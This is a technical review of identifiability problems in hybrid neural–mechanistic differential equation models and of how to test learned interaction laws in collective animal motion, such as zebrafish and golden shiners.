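### How a decay rate disappears into a learned function

Take a protein that promotes its own production. If X is the amount of protein, f(X) the unknown rate of production and d the unknown decay rate, then

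dX/dt = f(X) − dX

Changing the decay rate from d₁ to d₂ and adding (d₂ − d₁)X to f leaves the behavior of X exactly the same, because the two changes cancel. In the table, the true decay rate is 0.5 and the true production is X²/(1 + X²), which levels off at 1.

| X | f if d = 0.2 | f if d = 0.5 (true) | f if d = 1 | dX/dt in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
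| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.26 | 0.94 | 2.94 | −1.06 |

At X = 2, for instance, 0.8 − 0.5 × 2 and 1.8 − 1 × 2 both equal −0.2. Yet a biologist would draw quite different conclusions from the three versions of f, because production levels off with d = 0.5, keeps climbing with d = 1, and eventually turns negative with d = 0.2.

*Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) shows for this model how knowledge about the shape of f can exclude some of these versions. If production must level off at high X, only d = 0.5 remains, because any other value adds a straight line that never levels off. If we know only that production never falls as X increases, d can be 0.5 or anything larger. The rule that production can't be negative excludes d = 0.2 only if the data extend below X = 1/3 or above X = 3, because that version of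 f is positive between those values. The surest remedy is to measure d in a separate experiment, since f is then the measured rate of change plus dX.

*On Neural Differential Equations* (Kidger, 2022) describes two ways to limit how much of the equation the network represents. The first is to fit the known terms alone, freeze them, and train the network on whatever they fail to explain. The second is to penalise large networks, so that the network is used only where it is needed. Both methods produce a single answer, but the choice of answer is a convention, because every division between the known terms and the network fits the data equally well. With the first method, fitting −dX alone to the three rates in the table gives d ≈ 0.22, less than half the true value.

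The same ambiguity affects many models of populations and societies. Loman and colleagues list a population with a known form of growth and an unknown effect of crowding, an epidemic in which recovery slows in an unknown way as hospitals fill up, and two competing firms with unknown market effects. In each case, the known part contains an unmeasured constant, and the learned function can compensate for any change in it.

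### When the known terms add nothing

In the protein model, even perfect data determine only f(X) − dX, the whole right side of the equation. A neural ordinary differential equation, which replaces that whole side with a neural network, learns the same function. Loman and colleagues prove that such a fully learned model is structurally identifiable whenever all its variables are observed. Writing −dX as a separate term therefore adds no mechanistic knowledge, although it makes the model look half mechanistic.

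Readers can check a hybrid model for this problem. If a known term has a free coefficient that appears nowhere else in the model, and the network receives the same variables as the term, the network can reproduce the term, so the division between them is arbitrary.

The predator equation above fails this check. U₂ takes y as an input, so it could have absorbed any part of −θy. Rackauckas and colleagues penalised large weights and then kept only a few terms in the regression, and those choices determined how much of −θy U₂ absorbed. They also fitted a similar model to records of hares and lynx around Hudson Bay from 1900 to 1920, this time leaving the hares' birth rate free as well, and the regression again selected the product terms. In that fit, both equations had the problem, and there were no true values to compare against.

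The ambiguity disappears if we also require predation to stop when either species is absent. Without lynx, hares multiply at their own birth rate, so their growth gives that rate directly. Subtracting it from their growth when lynx are present gives the effect of the lynx. Loman and colleagues prove that with this restriction, and with both species observed, the birth rate, the death rate and both interaction functions are unique. But their proof uses cases where one species is missing. The lynx around Hudson Bay never disappeared, so the restriction would help there only as far as the network extrapolates sensibly from years with few lynx to years with none.

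### Variables that nobody measured

Matters get worse when some variables are hidden. Loman and colleagues start with two quantities that influence each other in the simplest possible way:

dX₁/dt = −aX₁ + bX₂

dX₂/dt = cX₁ − dX₂

Suppose X₁ is the activity of an animal on camera and X₂ that of its partner off camera. The constants b and c are then the influence of each on the other, while a and d describe how quickly each calms down by itself. To find out what the camera can reveal, differentiate the first equation and use both equations to eliminate X₂. The result is

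d²X₁/dt² + (a + d)·dX₁/dt + (ad − bc)·X₁ = 0

The recording therefore determines only a + d and ad − bc. These are 4 and 3 − 1 = 2 when (a, b, c, d) = (1, 1, 1, 3), and 4 and 4 − 2 = 2 when (a, b, c, d) = (2, 1, 2, 2). If the visible animal starts at 1, and the hidden one starts at 1 in the first case and at 2 in the second, the two recordings are identical at all times. So even perfect data on X₁ couldn't show whether the animals influence each other equally, as in the first case, or the visible animal has twice as much influence on its partner as it receives, as in the second.

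The predator–prey model behaves similarly when only the hares are counted. If the lynx were twice as numerous and each ate half as much, the hare numbers would be the same. When the effect of lynx on hares and the effect of hares on lynx are separate unknown functions, even the curve of lynx numbers over time could have a different shape, with higher or flatter peaks, without changing the hare numbers. The hares' own birth rate can still be identified from the hare counts.

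Whether the data determine an unknown function can depend on which variable is measured. Another of the paper's models is a loop in which X₂ drives X₁ through an unknown function, dX₁/dt = f(X₂) − cX₁, and X₁ drives X₂ in a known way, dX₂/dt = X₁ − dX₂. Measuring only X₁ makes f unique, even though f depends on X₂, provided f has no flat stretches and isn't itself a straight line. If only X₂ is measured, f can again absorb a straight line. Loman and colleagues confirmed this on noise-free simulated data from eight starting points. In the 25 best fits to X₁, the learned curves all lay on the true one. In the 25 best fits to X₂, they varied widely, although every fit matched the measurements. Knowing the starting values of both variables would have made f unique even when only X₂ was measured.

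No software yet does this algebra for unknown functions, and it may be difficult for large models. It also applies only to equations without noise, and models of fish and pedestrians need noise. Most researchers will therefore have to refit their models to find out whether the data single out one interaction term.

### Testing a fit by refitting it

Loman and Baker test the known constants and the learned function separately. Computing error bars for the network's weights is a poor way to start, because the weights can be ambiguous when the function isn't. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

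Researchers use the profile likelihood to check how well the data determine a constant such as the decay rate d. They fix d at one value, refit everything else, including the network, and record the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. They repeat this for a range of values. The values of d whose log-likelihood is within about 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval. A drop of 1.92 means that the data are about seven times less probable. A sharp peak in the curve means that the data determine d, given the rest of the model. If the curve is flat, the network can compensate for any change in d. For the protein model, the curve had a clear peak when production followed a standard formula with unknown constants, and a broad plateau when a network replaced the formula.

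To check the learned function, they refit the model from many random starting weights, keep 100 to 200 successful fits, and plot the learned functions together. In simulations, they count a fit as successful if it is at least as probable as the true model. With real data the true model is unknown, so a researcher would have to judge fits against the best one found. If the curves spread out, the data do not single out one function.

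Even if the curves agree, the function may not be unique. All the refits share the same data, type of network and training procedure, and any of these can prevent the program from finding other functions that fit. In the protein model, for example, the algebra allows any decay rate above the true one, but the measured plateau ended at a certain value. Loman and Baker think their network, with at most 12 hidden neurons, was too small to produce the steep lines that higher decay rates require. A researcher who didn't know the algebra could have mistaken this limit for information from the data. Agreement between networks fitted to separate halves of the data may also reflect the limits of the networks rather than the data.

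It is therefore worth repeating the refits with a larger network and a different type of function, such as a spline. A more direct test is to look for a rival model by fixing the decay rate at twice its estimated value, refitting, and checking whether the fit gets worse.

### What a learned function costs, and what it protects against

Loman and Baker found that making a model more flexible often adds surprisingly little uncertainty. In a two-variable version of the protein model, replacing the correct formula with a network barely widened the range of plausible decay rates or production curves. Whether they measured one variable or both mattered much more. When they measured both, the fits recovered the production curve even from noisy data. When they measured only one, the curves varied widely, but denser and cleaner measurements of that variable solved the problem, so it was practical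 rather than structural. In another model, they learned two functions at once, and the decay rate was nearly as certain as when both functions were known.

They also tested a model of insects that develop from eggs to larvae to adults, in which the unknown function was how crowding affects the death rate of larvae. They fitted the model to counts of larvae and adults and used it to predict the number of eggs. When a network replaced the correct formula, the predictions, the estimated egg-laying rate and the learned function all became much less accurate or less certain. This loss of accuracy or certainty has to be checked for each model.

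Restricting the network can recover much of the accuracy lost to its flexibility. Loman and Baker studied a chain of four substances, each suppressing production of the next, and measured only the last one. An unrestricted network gave poor estimates of the unmeasured substances. Forcing the learned function to decrease steadily helped, and also limiting it to the correct minimum and maximum made the results almost as good as those from the exact formula with known constants. This network even did better than the correct formula with unknown constants. That comparison favors the network, because the researchers gave it the true limits, which they would rarely know in a real study. But biologists often do know that an effect can only increase or only decrease, and they can build that into the network.

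The strongest argument for a learned function is that a wrong formula can do harm. In standard epidemic models, a healthy person's risk of infection is proportional to the number of infected people. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which the risk depended instead on powers of the numbers of healthy and infected people, then fitted several models to the number infected. The standard formula fitted the data well and gave a narrow confidence interval for the recovery rate, but the interval was centred on the wrong value, and the model predicted too large an outbreak. With a learned function, the interval was consistent with the true recovery rate and only slightly wider than with the correct formula.

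The error was modest in this example, but a narrow interval shows only that the data determine a constant within the chosen model. All of these tests also used simulated data, and the rest of the model outside the learned function was correct. In a study of real animals or people, some of the terms assumed to be known will be wrong, and the network will absorb part of that error.

### Better experiments and smaller networks

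Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, put error bars on the weights, but they keep their networks small enough for the error bars to be meaningful. They consider only networks with at least four measurements per adjustable number, and rank them both by how well they fit the data and by how well the data determine those numbers. On a simulated oscillator, a network with 32 adjustable numbers had an error of about 4% from a new starting point, compared with 12% to 14% for a conventional network with 1,362. The large network's size may not be the only reason it did worse, because they trained it by a different procedure and it also fitted its own training data less well, with an error of 7% to 8% compared with less than 1% for the small network.

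Their results on experimental design are more useful for someone planning a study. They fitted a half-known version of the oscillator to measurements from one starting point, and then to the same number of measurements divided between two. Using two starting points narrowed the widest confidence interval from 881% of the estimated value to 278%. Deleting small, uncertain weights reduced it to 84%, although that figure is valid only if the deleted weights really are zero.

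Strouwen reports a similar effect in a simulated tank of growing microbes, where the unknown function related growth to food concentration. When he used a feeding schedule designed to reveal this function, nearly all the sampled formulas were fractions resembling the true one. When he used a random schedule, the samples were a mix of unrelated formulas. Researchers who only observe a system can't control its inputs, but they can choose recordings that cover varied conditions.

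### A misfit that suggested a hypothesis

Sometimes the most informative result is that even a flexible model doesn't fit. *Biologically-informed neural networks guide mechanistic modeling from sparse experimental data* (Lagergren, Nardini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using data from earlier experiments. Biologists had grown a layer of prostate cancer cells, scratched a gap in it and counted the cells as they filled the gap. The experiments covered six starting densities, each with counts at 37 usable positions and five times over two days.

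The team started from an equation for the cell density u:

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x[D(u)·∂u/∂x] + G(u)·u

D describes how readily cells spread and G how fast they multiply, and both can depend on how crowded the cells are. Modellers usually choose formulas for D and G. Lagergren and colleagues instead used three neural networks, one each for D, G and the cell density. They trained the three together so that the density matched the counts and satisfied the equation. They required D to stay level or increase with crowding, G to stay level or decrease, and both to stay within realistic limits. To check the result, they solved the equation with the learned D and G and compared the solution with the counts.

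The model fit the data excellently at low starting densities, but at high ones its cells spread and multiplied too fast during the first day. The networks for D and G could already take almost any shape within their limits, so a better formula for either was unlikely to help. Lagergren and colleagues suspected that something outside the equation was slowing the cells. They multiplied both terms by another learned function, T(t), which had to stay between 0 and 1 and could only rise with time. This removed nearly all of the misfit, with T starting low and approaching 1 after about a day.

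They offer two biological explanations for the delay. Scratching may damage the cells at the edge, which then block the healthy ones behind them, or many cells in a crowded layer may already have stopped moving and dividing before the scratch. Most experiments of this kind report results from the first 24 hours, so a delay in that period could help explain why these experiments are so hard to reproduce.

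The team then replaced the networks with short formulas: a constant plus a power of density for D, a straight line for G and an S-shaped curve for T. The resulting equation scored better than the two standard ones for five of the six starting densities, on a measure that penalises extra constants.

The evidence for some kind of delay is fairly good, since including one corrected a systematic error across several experiments, but the evidence for the particular D and G is weaker. If the equation described the cells correctly, its constants should be the same at every starting density, but the baseline rate of spreading ranged from 96 to 804 µm² per hour and the growth rate from 0.053 to 0.095 per hour. Lagergren and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be insufficient to separate spreading, growth and delay, or that the equation may still lack a mechanism. They propose fitting all six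 experiments together with shared constants for spreading and growth, and a separate delay for each experiment.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show which explanation of the delay is right, because a function of time can reproduce the effect of anything that changes during the first day. Biologists could test the explanations by growing the cells around a removable barrier instead of scratching them. If damage causes the delay, the delay should disappear, and if crowding causes it, it should persist in the densest layers.

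## Why good prediction does not show a good interaction term

Researchers usually choose between fitted models by their error on held-out data. When self-propulsion accounts for most of the animals' motion, this criterion can favour the model with the worse interaction term. Gutleb (2026) demonstrated the problem on simulated groups in *Interpretable many-body interaction laws for collective motion from few trajectories*, then tried other ways of judging laws learned from real fish.

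### Splitting an acceleration by the number of bodies

Gutleb's method writes an individual's acceleration as a sum:

a = F₁ + Σⱼ F₂(j) + Σⱼ﹤ₖ F₃(j, k) + …

F₁ depends only on the individual's own motion. F₂ is the effect of one neighbour alone, and F₃ is any effect two neighbours have together beyond their separate effects. The individual counts as a body too, so F₂ is a two-body term and F₃ is a three-body term. The general equation of motion used so far includes terms only up to F₂.

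Suppose a fish doesn't accelerate when it swims alone, and either of two neighbours by itself makes it accelerate to the left at 10 mm/s². If it accelerates to the left at 14 mm/s² when both are there, F₃ is 14 − 10 − 10 = −6 mm/s².

The split is unique because each term is zero when a fish has too few neighbours for it. The acceleration of a lone fish gives F₁. Subtracting F₁ from the acceleration of a fish with one neighbour gives F₂, and fish with two neighbours then give F₃. Real recordings seldom contain these cases, so the program fits all the terms together. If almost every fish in the data has ten or more neighbours, the split depends partly on how the fitted functions extrapolate to sparser groups.

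A fish with 30 neighbours has 435 pairs of neighbours and 4,060 triples, so adding up the terms one by one is slow. The usual shortcut is to calculate a number for each neighbour, add the numbers, and multiply the sums. But if three neighbours have the values 1, 2 and 3, the square of their sum is 36, and 14 of that comes from multiplying each value by itself. Those products depend on one neighbour at a time, so they belong in F₂. *Atomic Cluster Expansion without Self-Interaction* (Ho, Gutleb and Ortner, 2024) gives an efficient way to subtract them in models of atoms. Gutleb extended the method to animals, whose responses also depend on velocities.

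### Tests with known rules

Gutleb simulated groups of 30 individuals under several rules and fitted the model to 32 short runs of each. One rule was purely pairwise. In another, an individual with neighbours on opposite sides also matched their average velocity, a three-body effect. The most complicated smooth rule had two-, three- and four-body terms of similar size. The model recovered each of these terms with an error of at most 0.22% of the typical acceleration in two dimensions and 0.37% in three. When the true rule was pairwise, the model added almost no three- or four-body terms.

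A model restricted to pairwise interactions failed on every many-body rule. Its pair term also absorbed part of the three-body effect. This distorted the term's curve, and a reader could not detect the distortion from the curve alone.

The method did poorly on rules with sharp zones, such as "turn away from any neighbour closer than one unit, and otherwise align with those closer than three". The attention network of Heras and colleagues, released as SocialNet, did slightly better but still badly. The method builds its terms from smooth polynomials, which can't jump at a boundary, and its error stayed large even on the training data. A smooth law learned from real fish is therefore no evidence against sharp zones.

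SocialNet made far larger errors than Gutleb's model on the smooth rules. The comparison somewhat favours Gutleb's model, because its terms faded with distance in the same way as the simulated interactions, while SocialNet had no cutoff distance and had to learn that distant neighbours don't matter.

### How the score can rise while the law gets worse

In those simulations, the rule determined all motion. To imitate real animals, Gutleb added a drive d, so that a = F + d, where F is the known rule. The drive either wandered randomly or pulsed like the swimming of fish that alternate bursts and glides. Its mean square was about twice that of F, so a model that reproduced F exactly would still have an R squared of only about 0.33.

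Gutleb next gave the models each individual's past motion as an input. Since the drive changes gradually, past motion predicts much of the next acceleration, and R squared rose several-fold. But the learned force moved further from F, and its error became larger than that of a model that predicts no force.

A model can predict better than the perfect force law and still give a worse estimate of the force than assuming there is none. Suppose the mean square of F is 1 and that of the drive is 2. A model that ignores the neighbours but accounts for three-quarters of the drive's mean square leaves a squared error of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 out of 3, for an R squared of 0.5. The perfect law predicts F but none of the drive, so its error is 2. But if we read the first model's output as the force, its squared error is 1 for the missing F plus 1.5 for the predicted drive, or 2.5, compared with 1 for predicting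 no force.

This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because it counts everything the model predicts as force, including the part that comes from the drive. In a fairer comparison, Gutleb fitted a separate self term for the individual's past together with the interactions, and compared only the interaction part with the truth. That part was still less accurate than in a model that was not given the past.

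Least squares assigns part of the neighbours' influence to the self term because an individual's past motion is correlated with its neighbours' motion. If a fish's neighbours are pulling it to the left now, they were probably also pulling it to the left a moment ago, so its past acceleration already contains some of their influence.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a fish's acceleration is the sum of the pull from its neighbours, with variance 1, and its own drive, with variance 2. At each time step, the pull and the drive each keep 80% of their previous value and gain a new random change. The true coefficient of the pull is 1. With unlimited data, least squares gives the following results.

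| Inputs | Coefficient of current pull | R squared |
|---|---|---|
| Current pull | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Current pull and past acceleration, together | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Current pull first, then past acceleration on the remainder | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Current pull, past pull and past acceleration, together | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Adding past acceleration more than doubles the score and cuts the estimated interaction by more than half.

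The third row shows Gutleb's remedy, the staged fit. The program first fits the interactions without the self term, then fits the self term to what they leave unexplained. In the simulations, this left the interactions unchanged and still achieved most of the R squared of the joint fit.

The fourth row is a remedy from statistics. Political scientists meet the same problem when they explain a president's approval by consumer sentiment and past approval. As Cook and Webb (2021), in *Lagged Outcomes, Lagged Predictors, and Lagged Errors*, explain, past approval picks up the persistence of the errors, so its coefficient is generally too large and those of slow-moving predictors are too small. If yₜ = βxₜ + uₜ, and the error uₜ is ρuₜ₋₁ plus fresh noise eₜ, then

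yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + βxₜ − ρβxₜ₋₁ + eₜ

A model that includes yₜ₋₁ therefore needs xₜ₋₁ as well. The equation also provides a test, because the coefficient of xₜ₋₁ should be minus the product of the other two coefficients. If it isn't, the past pull has an effect of its own, which in a fish might be a delayed reaction. But for a flexible model with many neighbours, adding every neighbour's past greatly increases the number of inputs.

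The staged fit can also get the interaction wrong, because its first stage represents the fish's own motion only by its current velocity. Any other self-propelled movement that coincides with the neighbours' positions is attributed to the interaction. In the example, a covariance of 0.5 between pull and drive would raise the coefficient from 1 to 1.5. Gutleb's simulated drives were random for each individual, but real fish may start their bursts together or turn at the same wall. Gutleb's software can fit the two parts in either order or jointly. It is worth doing all three and distrusting any feature of the interaction that appears in only one of the fits.

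### The same failure in pedestrians and drivers

Models that predict where pedestrians will walk often take the neighbours' paths as inputs, and their designers have credited part of the models' accuracy to this. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each input contributed to the predictions of leading models. On the standard benchmarks, only the pedestrian's own past path mattered. On a task with richer social interaction, the models used the neighbours' paths to some extent.

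*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) gave networks the neighbours' true future paths. The networks still couldn't make use of them, and one predicted a path that ran into a neighbour. The paper suggests that interactions between pedestrians may be unpredictable, or that their average effect on people's paths may be small. If the effect is small, a correct avoidance rule will hardly reduce an error averaged over hours of ordinary walking, so researchers should separately score the moments when two people are on a collision course.

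Engineers who train programs to imitate human drivers call a similar failure the copycat problem. A program that is given its own recent actions can score well by repeating the last one, and one that is given the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each case has so far needed its own fix, and that no fix has been shown to work on another case. The general remedy is to ask the human expert what to do in the situations the program gets into, which is expensive when the experts are drivers and impossible when the data are recordings of fish.

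### What the fish data show

Gutleb could check the models only indirectly on real fish. The data were eight of Heras and colleagues' zebrafish videos and ten trials with 10 to 151 golden shiners, a small schooling fish. The models predicted accelerations over steps of about 0.1 seconds. Gutleb fitted them to all but one video or trial, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each. The table gives R squared in percent for the self model alone and with interactions added.

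| Fish and model | Self, no frames skipped | With interactions | Self, three frames skipped | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish, Gutleb | 10.5 | 11.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Zebrafish, SocialNet with past | 5.6 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Zebrafish, SocialNet without past | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Golden shiners, Gutleb | 9.4 | 11.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Golden shiners, SocialNet with past | 4.0 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

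Heras and colleagues' much higher accuracy of 85% was for the direction of clear turns over a full second. These scores are for acceleration over a tenth of a second, much more of which comes from random movement and tracking errors.

Gutleb first recommends checking that the inputs share no video frames with the target. An acceleration calculated from three positions shares two of them with the acceleration one step earlier, so the same tracking errors enter both. Even if a fish weren't accelerating, those errors alone would make one value predict the next with an R squared of 0.44. All the figures in the table avoid this overlap, and the right-hand columns leave a further gap of three frames. The gap cut the zebrafish self model's score by nearly two-thirds but reduced the gain from interactions only from 1.4 to 1.1 points, so very brief effects in the fish's own motion can't explain most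 of that gain. The check doesn't catch errors that outlast the gap, such as a tracker repeatedly misplacing two fish when their images merge, and it doesn't account for the effects of walls or food.

Another check is whether adding interactions improves on a model of the fish's own motion. It did in every zebrafish video and every shiner trial, which is good evidence that the neighbours' positions and velocities contain some information that the self model lacks. The size of the gain is much harder to interpret. SocialNet gained more than Gutleb's model (3.1 points against 1.4 for zebrafish), but its self model was about half as good, and its interaction part could make up for what that model missed. A strong self model can instead make the gain smaller. In the earlier numerical example, past acceleration alone has an R squared of 0.64, and adding the neighbours' pull raises it only to 0.69,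 although the pull causes a third of the variation. So the small gains in the table don't show that fish hardly respond to one another.

The last of the three checks is to fit the law separately to two disjoint halves of the data, apply both versions to the same held-out situations, and compare the results. Gutleb alternated blocks of time between the halves and measured the disagreement as

‖F_A − F_B‖ / √[(‖F_A‖² + ‖F_B‖²)/2]

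where F_A and F_B are the two learned laws and the double bars denote the overall size of their predictions. Identical laws score 0, and unrelated laws of equal size score about 1.4. With 1,000 samples per half, SocialNet's two laws differed by more than their own size in both species, while Gutleb's differed far less. At least one of SocialNet's laws must have been badly wrong.

Agreement between two halves of the data is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both halves can produce the same error. In the numerical example, each half would give the false coefficient of 0.46. The tank walls, which probably caused the false region in Heras and colleagues' maps, are also present in both halves. The limits of a model can also produce agreement, as in the refits of the protein model. Gutleb gave both halves the same complexity penalty and used a relative measure so that a model couldn't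 score well merely by shrinking its predictions, but a rigid model still has an advantage.

The comparison also included F₁, the response to a fish's own velocity. Two laws could agree mainly on how fish slow down after a burst and still differ on how fish respond to their neighbours. It would be more informative to calculate the disagreement for the interaction terms alone, and to split the data by tank or by group of fish instead of by time.

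### A three-body term in golden shiners

The most interesting biological result is that the shiners' total response stopped growing in crowded neighbourhoods. The sum of the two-body terms grew with the number of neighbours, but the three-body term increasingly opposed it. This happened in every trial with dense neighbourhoods, even when Gutleb left that trial out of the fit. The model with three-body terms also predicted better than the pair-only model in every trial. These results fit with *Inferring the structure and dynamics of interactions in schooling fish* (Katz, Tunstrom and colleagues, 2011), which found substantial three-body effects in groups of three fish of the same species and weaker forces at long range in larger groups.

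A three-body term can arise even if a fish doesn't react to particular pairs of neighbours. If the fish averages its neighbours' pulls, for example, one neighbour produces a pull of 10 and two in nearly the same place still produce 10, so F₃ is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. A fish that attends to only a few neighbours, or can't see those hidden behind others, would also respond less to each neighbour in a crowd. There is good evidence that a shiner's response to several neighbours isn't the sum of its responses to each one, but we can't tell from it which of these processes is responsible. Gutleb suggests comparing them by building each into the model's choice of neighbours.

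The formula is also unreliable in groups denser than those in the data. With a pull of 10 per neighbour and −10 per pair, four neighbours in the same place would give a total of 40 − 60 = −20, which is a push, whereas true averaging still gives a pull of 10. The four- and higher-body terms would have to correct this.

### Letting the model run

Free-running simulation is a further check. The model starts from a real situation and then receives only its own output at each step, so small errors can build up. In Gutleb's simulated groups with four-body rules, the pair-only and three-body models drifted away from the true paths, while the four-body model stayed close. Real animals move partly at random, so their paths can't be expected to match the simulation, and researchers instead compare statistics such as speeds and distances between individuals.

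In *Predicting the long-term collective behaviour of fish pairs with deep learning*, Papaspyros, Escobedo and colleagues (2024) ran a long-term test on pairs of rummy-nose tetras in a round tank. They trained a neural network on about four hours of tracks, used it to simulate nearly 17 hours of swimming, and compared nine statistics with those of the real fish. The test revealed faults that don't show up in short-term accuracy. Networks that output only the average next acceleration predicted that average very accurately, but they lacked the random variation that real fish show. A network adapted from pedestrian forecasting captured the short-term motion but failed completely to reproduce how the fish behave near the wall.

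As a compromise, *Evaluation metrics for behaviour modeling* (2020) proposes simulating one fly for several steps while the others follow their recorded paths. This makes it easier to find where errors accumulate. However, the recorded neighbours were reacting to the real fly, so their paths contain some information about where it went.

Free-running tests need a model of the tank walls, or the simulated fish swim out of the tank. Gutleb's model doesn't include the walls, so it hasn't passed such a test on real fish. Papaspyros and colleagues had their program reject any move that would take a fish outside the tank.

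The main weakness of these tests is that very different rules can produce the same group behaviour. Papaspyros and colleagues compared their network with an equation-based model in which fish choose a new direction only at each burst of swimming, according to explicit attraction and alignment functions. The two models matched the real fish about equally well overall, though the long-lasting correlations in the fish's motion faded too quickly in both. The network's interaction can't be read off at all, so its success provides little evidence about whether the functions in the equation-based model are right.

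A simulation can predict well without including any interaction. *Data-Driven Stochastic Modeling of Schooling Fish* (2025) generates one random path for the centre of a school and an independent random path around that centre for each fish. No simulated fish responds to any other, yet the schools reproduce many properties of real ones, including how often the fish are aligned and how long each spends at the edge. The paper presents its equations as an averaged description of whatever the fish do to each other, so they are an effective law. But a researcher who had fitted an interaction term and matched real schools equally well could easily have taken the match as proof that the term was right.

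## Checking a learned interaction term against hypotheses

A model with the wrong interaction term can predict held-out motion and reproduce the statistics of a whole school, so researchers also have to test the term itself. A thorough check has six steps:

1. Write down what each rival hypothesis predicts for the term: its sign, shape or range.
2. Probe the term with one or two neighbours, in situations that occur in the data.
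3. Run the whole method on simulated groups that follow each rival rule, and on real records with the neighbours shuffled.
4. Refit the model to put an error band on the term.
5. Compare a quantity that the term implies with an independent measurement.
6. Fit a short formula to the term and study where it fails.

### Predictions before plots

Almost any learned map resembles some plausible behaviour when plotted, so a hypothesis can fail only if researchers write down its predictions before they see the map. The table lists such predictions for a model that predicts a fish's turn from the position and heading of one neighbour.

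| Hypothesis | Neighbour straight ahead, heading left | Neighbour on the left, same heading | Pattern survives shuffling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to the neighbour's position | No turn | Left turn | No |
| Matching the neighbour's heading | Left turn | No turn | No |
| Attraction to where the neighbour will soon be | Left turn | Left turn | No |
| Both fish following a curved wall | Left turn | No fixed direction | Partly |

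The first two situations distinguish attraction from matching, but they can't tell apart a fish that does both and a fish that steers toward where its neighbour is about to be, because either fish would turn left in both situations.

*Telling coordination from coincidence* (Couture, 2026) examines how much of a group's behaviour comes from interaction. Couture wrote the predictions and pass marks for each experiment into the analysis code, and a log recorded a digital fingerprint of the file before the code ran. In the final round of the fish analysis, all seven predictions held for one species and six of eight held for another. Couture also reports that two earlier rounds failed, which readers need to know to judge how surprising the final success is.

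### Probing where there are data

A researcher can probe a neural network by giving it an invented scene with one neighbour at a chosen position and velocity. Moving the neighbour while holding everything else fixed maps the interaction. Adding a second neighbour tests for three-body effects like the one in golden shiners.

The network returns an output for any scene, including scenes that never happen. With six inputs divided into ten ranges each, there are a million combinations, and real animals produce only a small fraction of them. In *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish*, Escobedo, Reynaud and colleagues (2026) therefore plot each learned function over the distribution of the data used to learn it. Their curves for attraction and alignment peak when two fish are 7 to 9 cm apart and decline beyond 12 cm, but they warn that the decline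 is unreliable because the fish were rarely so far apart. *Learning general pair interactions between self-propelled particles* (2025) includes a similar caution about particles that face away from each other, for which it has few observations.

If every fish in the data had many neighbours, it is safer to start from real frames, move or remove one neighbour, and average the change in the output over many frames.

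### Saliency and attention weights

Saliency, the derivative of a network's output with respect to one of its inputs, measures the effect of a very small change in that input, which can differ greatly from the input's importance. In the zebrafish network of Heras and colleagues, the probability of a right turn was p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted average of the neighbours' evidence. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A neighbour that makes the direction of the turn almost certain can therefore have almost no saliency.

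Saliency is also ambiguous when inputs vary together. If x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data, the functions x₁ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ make identical predictions, but the first has saliencies of 1 and 0, and the second has saliencies of 3 and −2.

An attention weight gives a neighbour's share in the average, but the neighbour's effect on the result also depends on how far its evidence differs from that of the others. If two neighbours in the same network both contribute evidence of 2 and have weights of 3 and 1, then z = (6 + 2)/4 = 2. The first neighbour has 75% of the attention, but z would still be 2 without it.

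Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Maps of the plain derivative changed, but some popular kinds of saliency map hardly did, so those could not have been showing what the network had learned. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in text classifiers often disagreed with derivative-based measures, and that very different weights could give nearly the same predictions.

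Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network might never learn the alternative weights, and proposed comparing learned attention with fixed, equal weights. If equal weights predict just as well, the learned weights carry little information. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used methods of dividing an output among its inputs can do no better than guessing when used to predict how the output responds to a changed input. Running the model repeatedly on changed inputs measures that response directly.

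Saliency summarizes a learned rule fairly well when the inputs vary independently in the data, the response is nearly linear over the range of interest, and refitted networks give similar results. Attention weights are informative when replacing them with equal weights worsens predictions and removing a highly weighted neighbour changes the output. Even under these conditions, both describe only the fitted network, so the other checks are needed to test whether the network describes the animals' behaviour.

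### Simulated rivals and shuffled neighbours

A positive control shows whether the method can find a rule that is present. The researcher simulates a group with a known rule, adds realistic tracking errors, keeps the same amount of data, and runs every step of the analysis. Simulating rival rules is also important, because if simulated fish that only attract each other produce the same map as the real fish, the map is not evidence for alignment.

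In *Selection rules for the harmonic spectroscopy of animal decisions* (2026), a study of how animals choose between two targets, Gutleb simulated eight rival rules and passed them all through the same estimator as the recordings. Some of the rules violated mirror symmetry, a common assumption of the models. In one of these, individuals followed neighbours on their left more strongly than those on their right.

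A control provides much weaker evidence when it differs from the real analysis. In *Dynamical Modeling of Collective Behavior from Pigeon Flight Data* (2012), Dieck Kattas, Xu and Small first tested their method on a simulated two-dimensional flock, using a model with two inputs. One of their models for real pigeons was three-dimensional and had 12 inputs. Success with the small model does not show that the larger one would have recovered a known rule from data as limited as the pigeon data.

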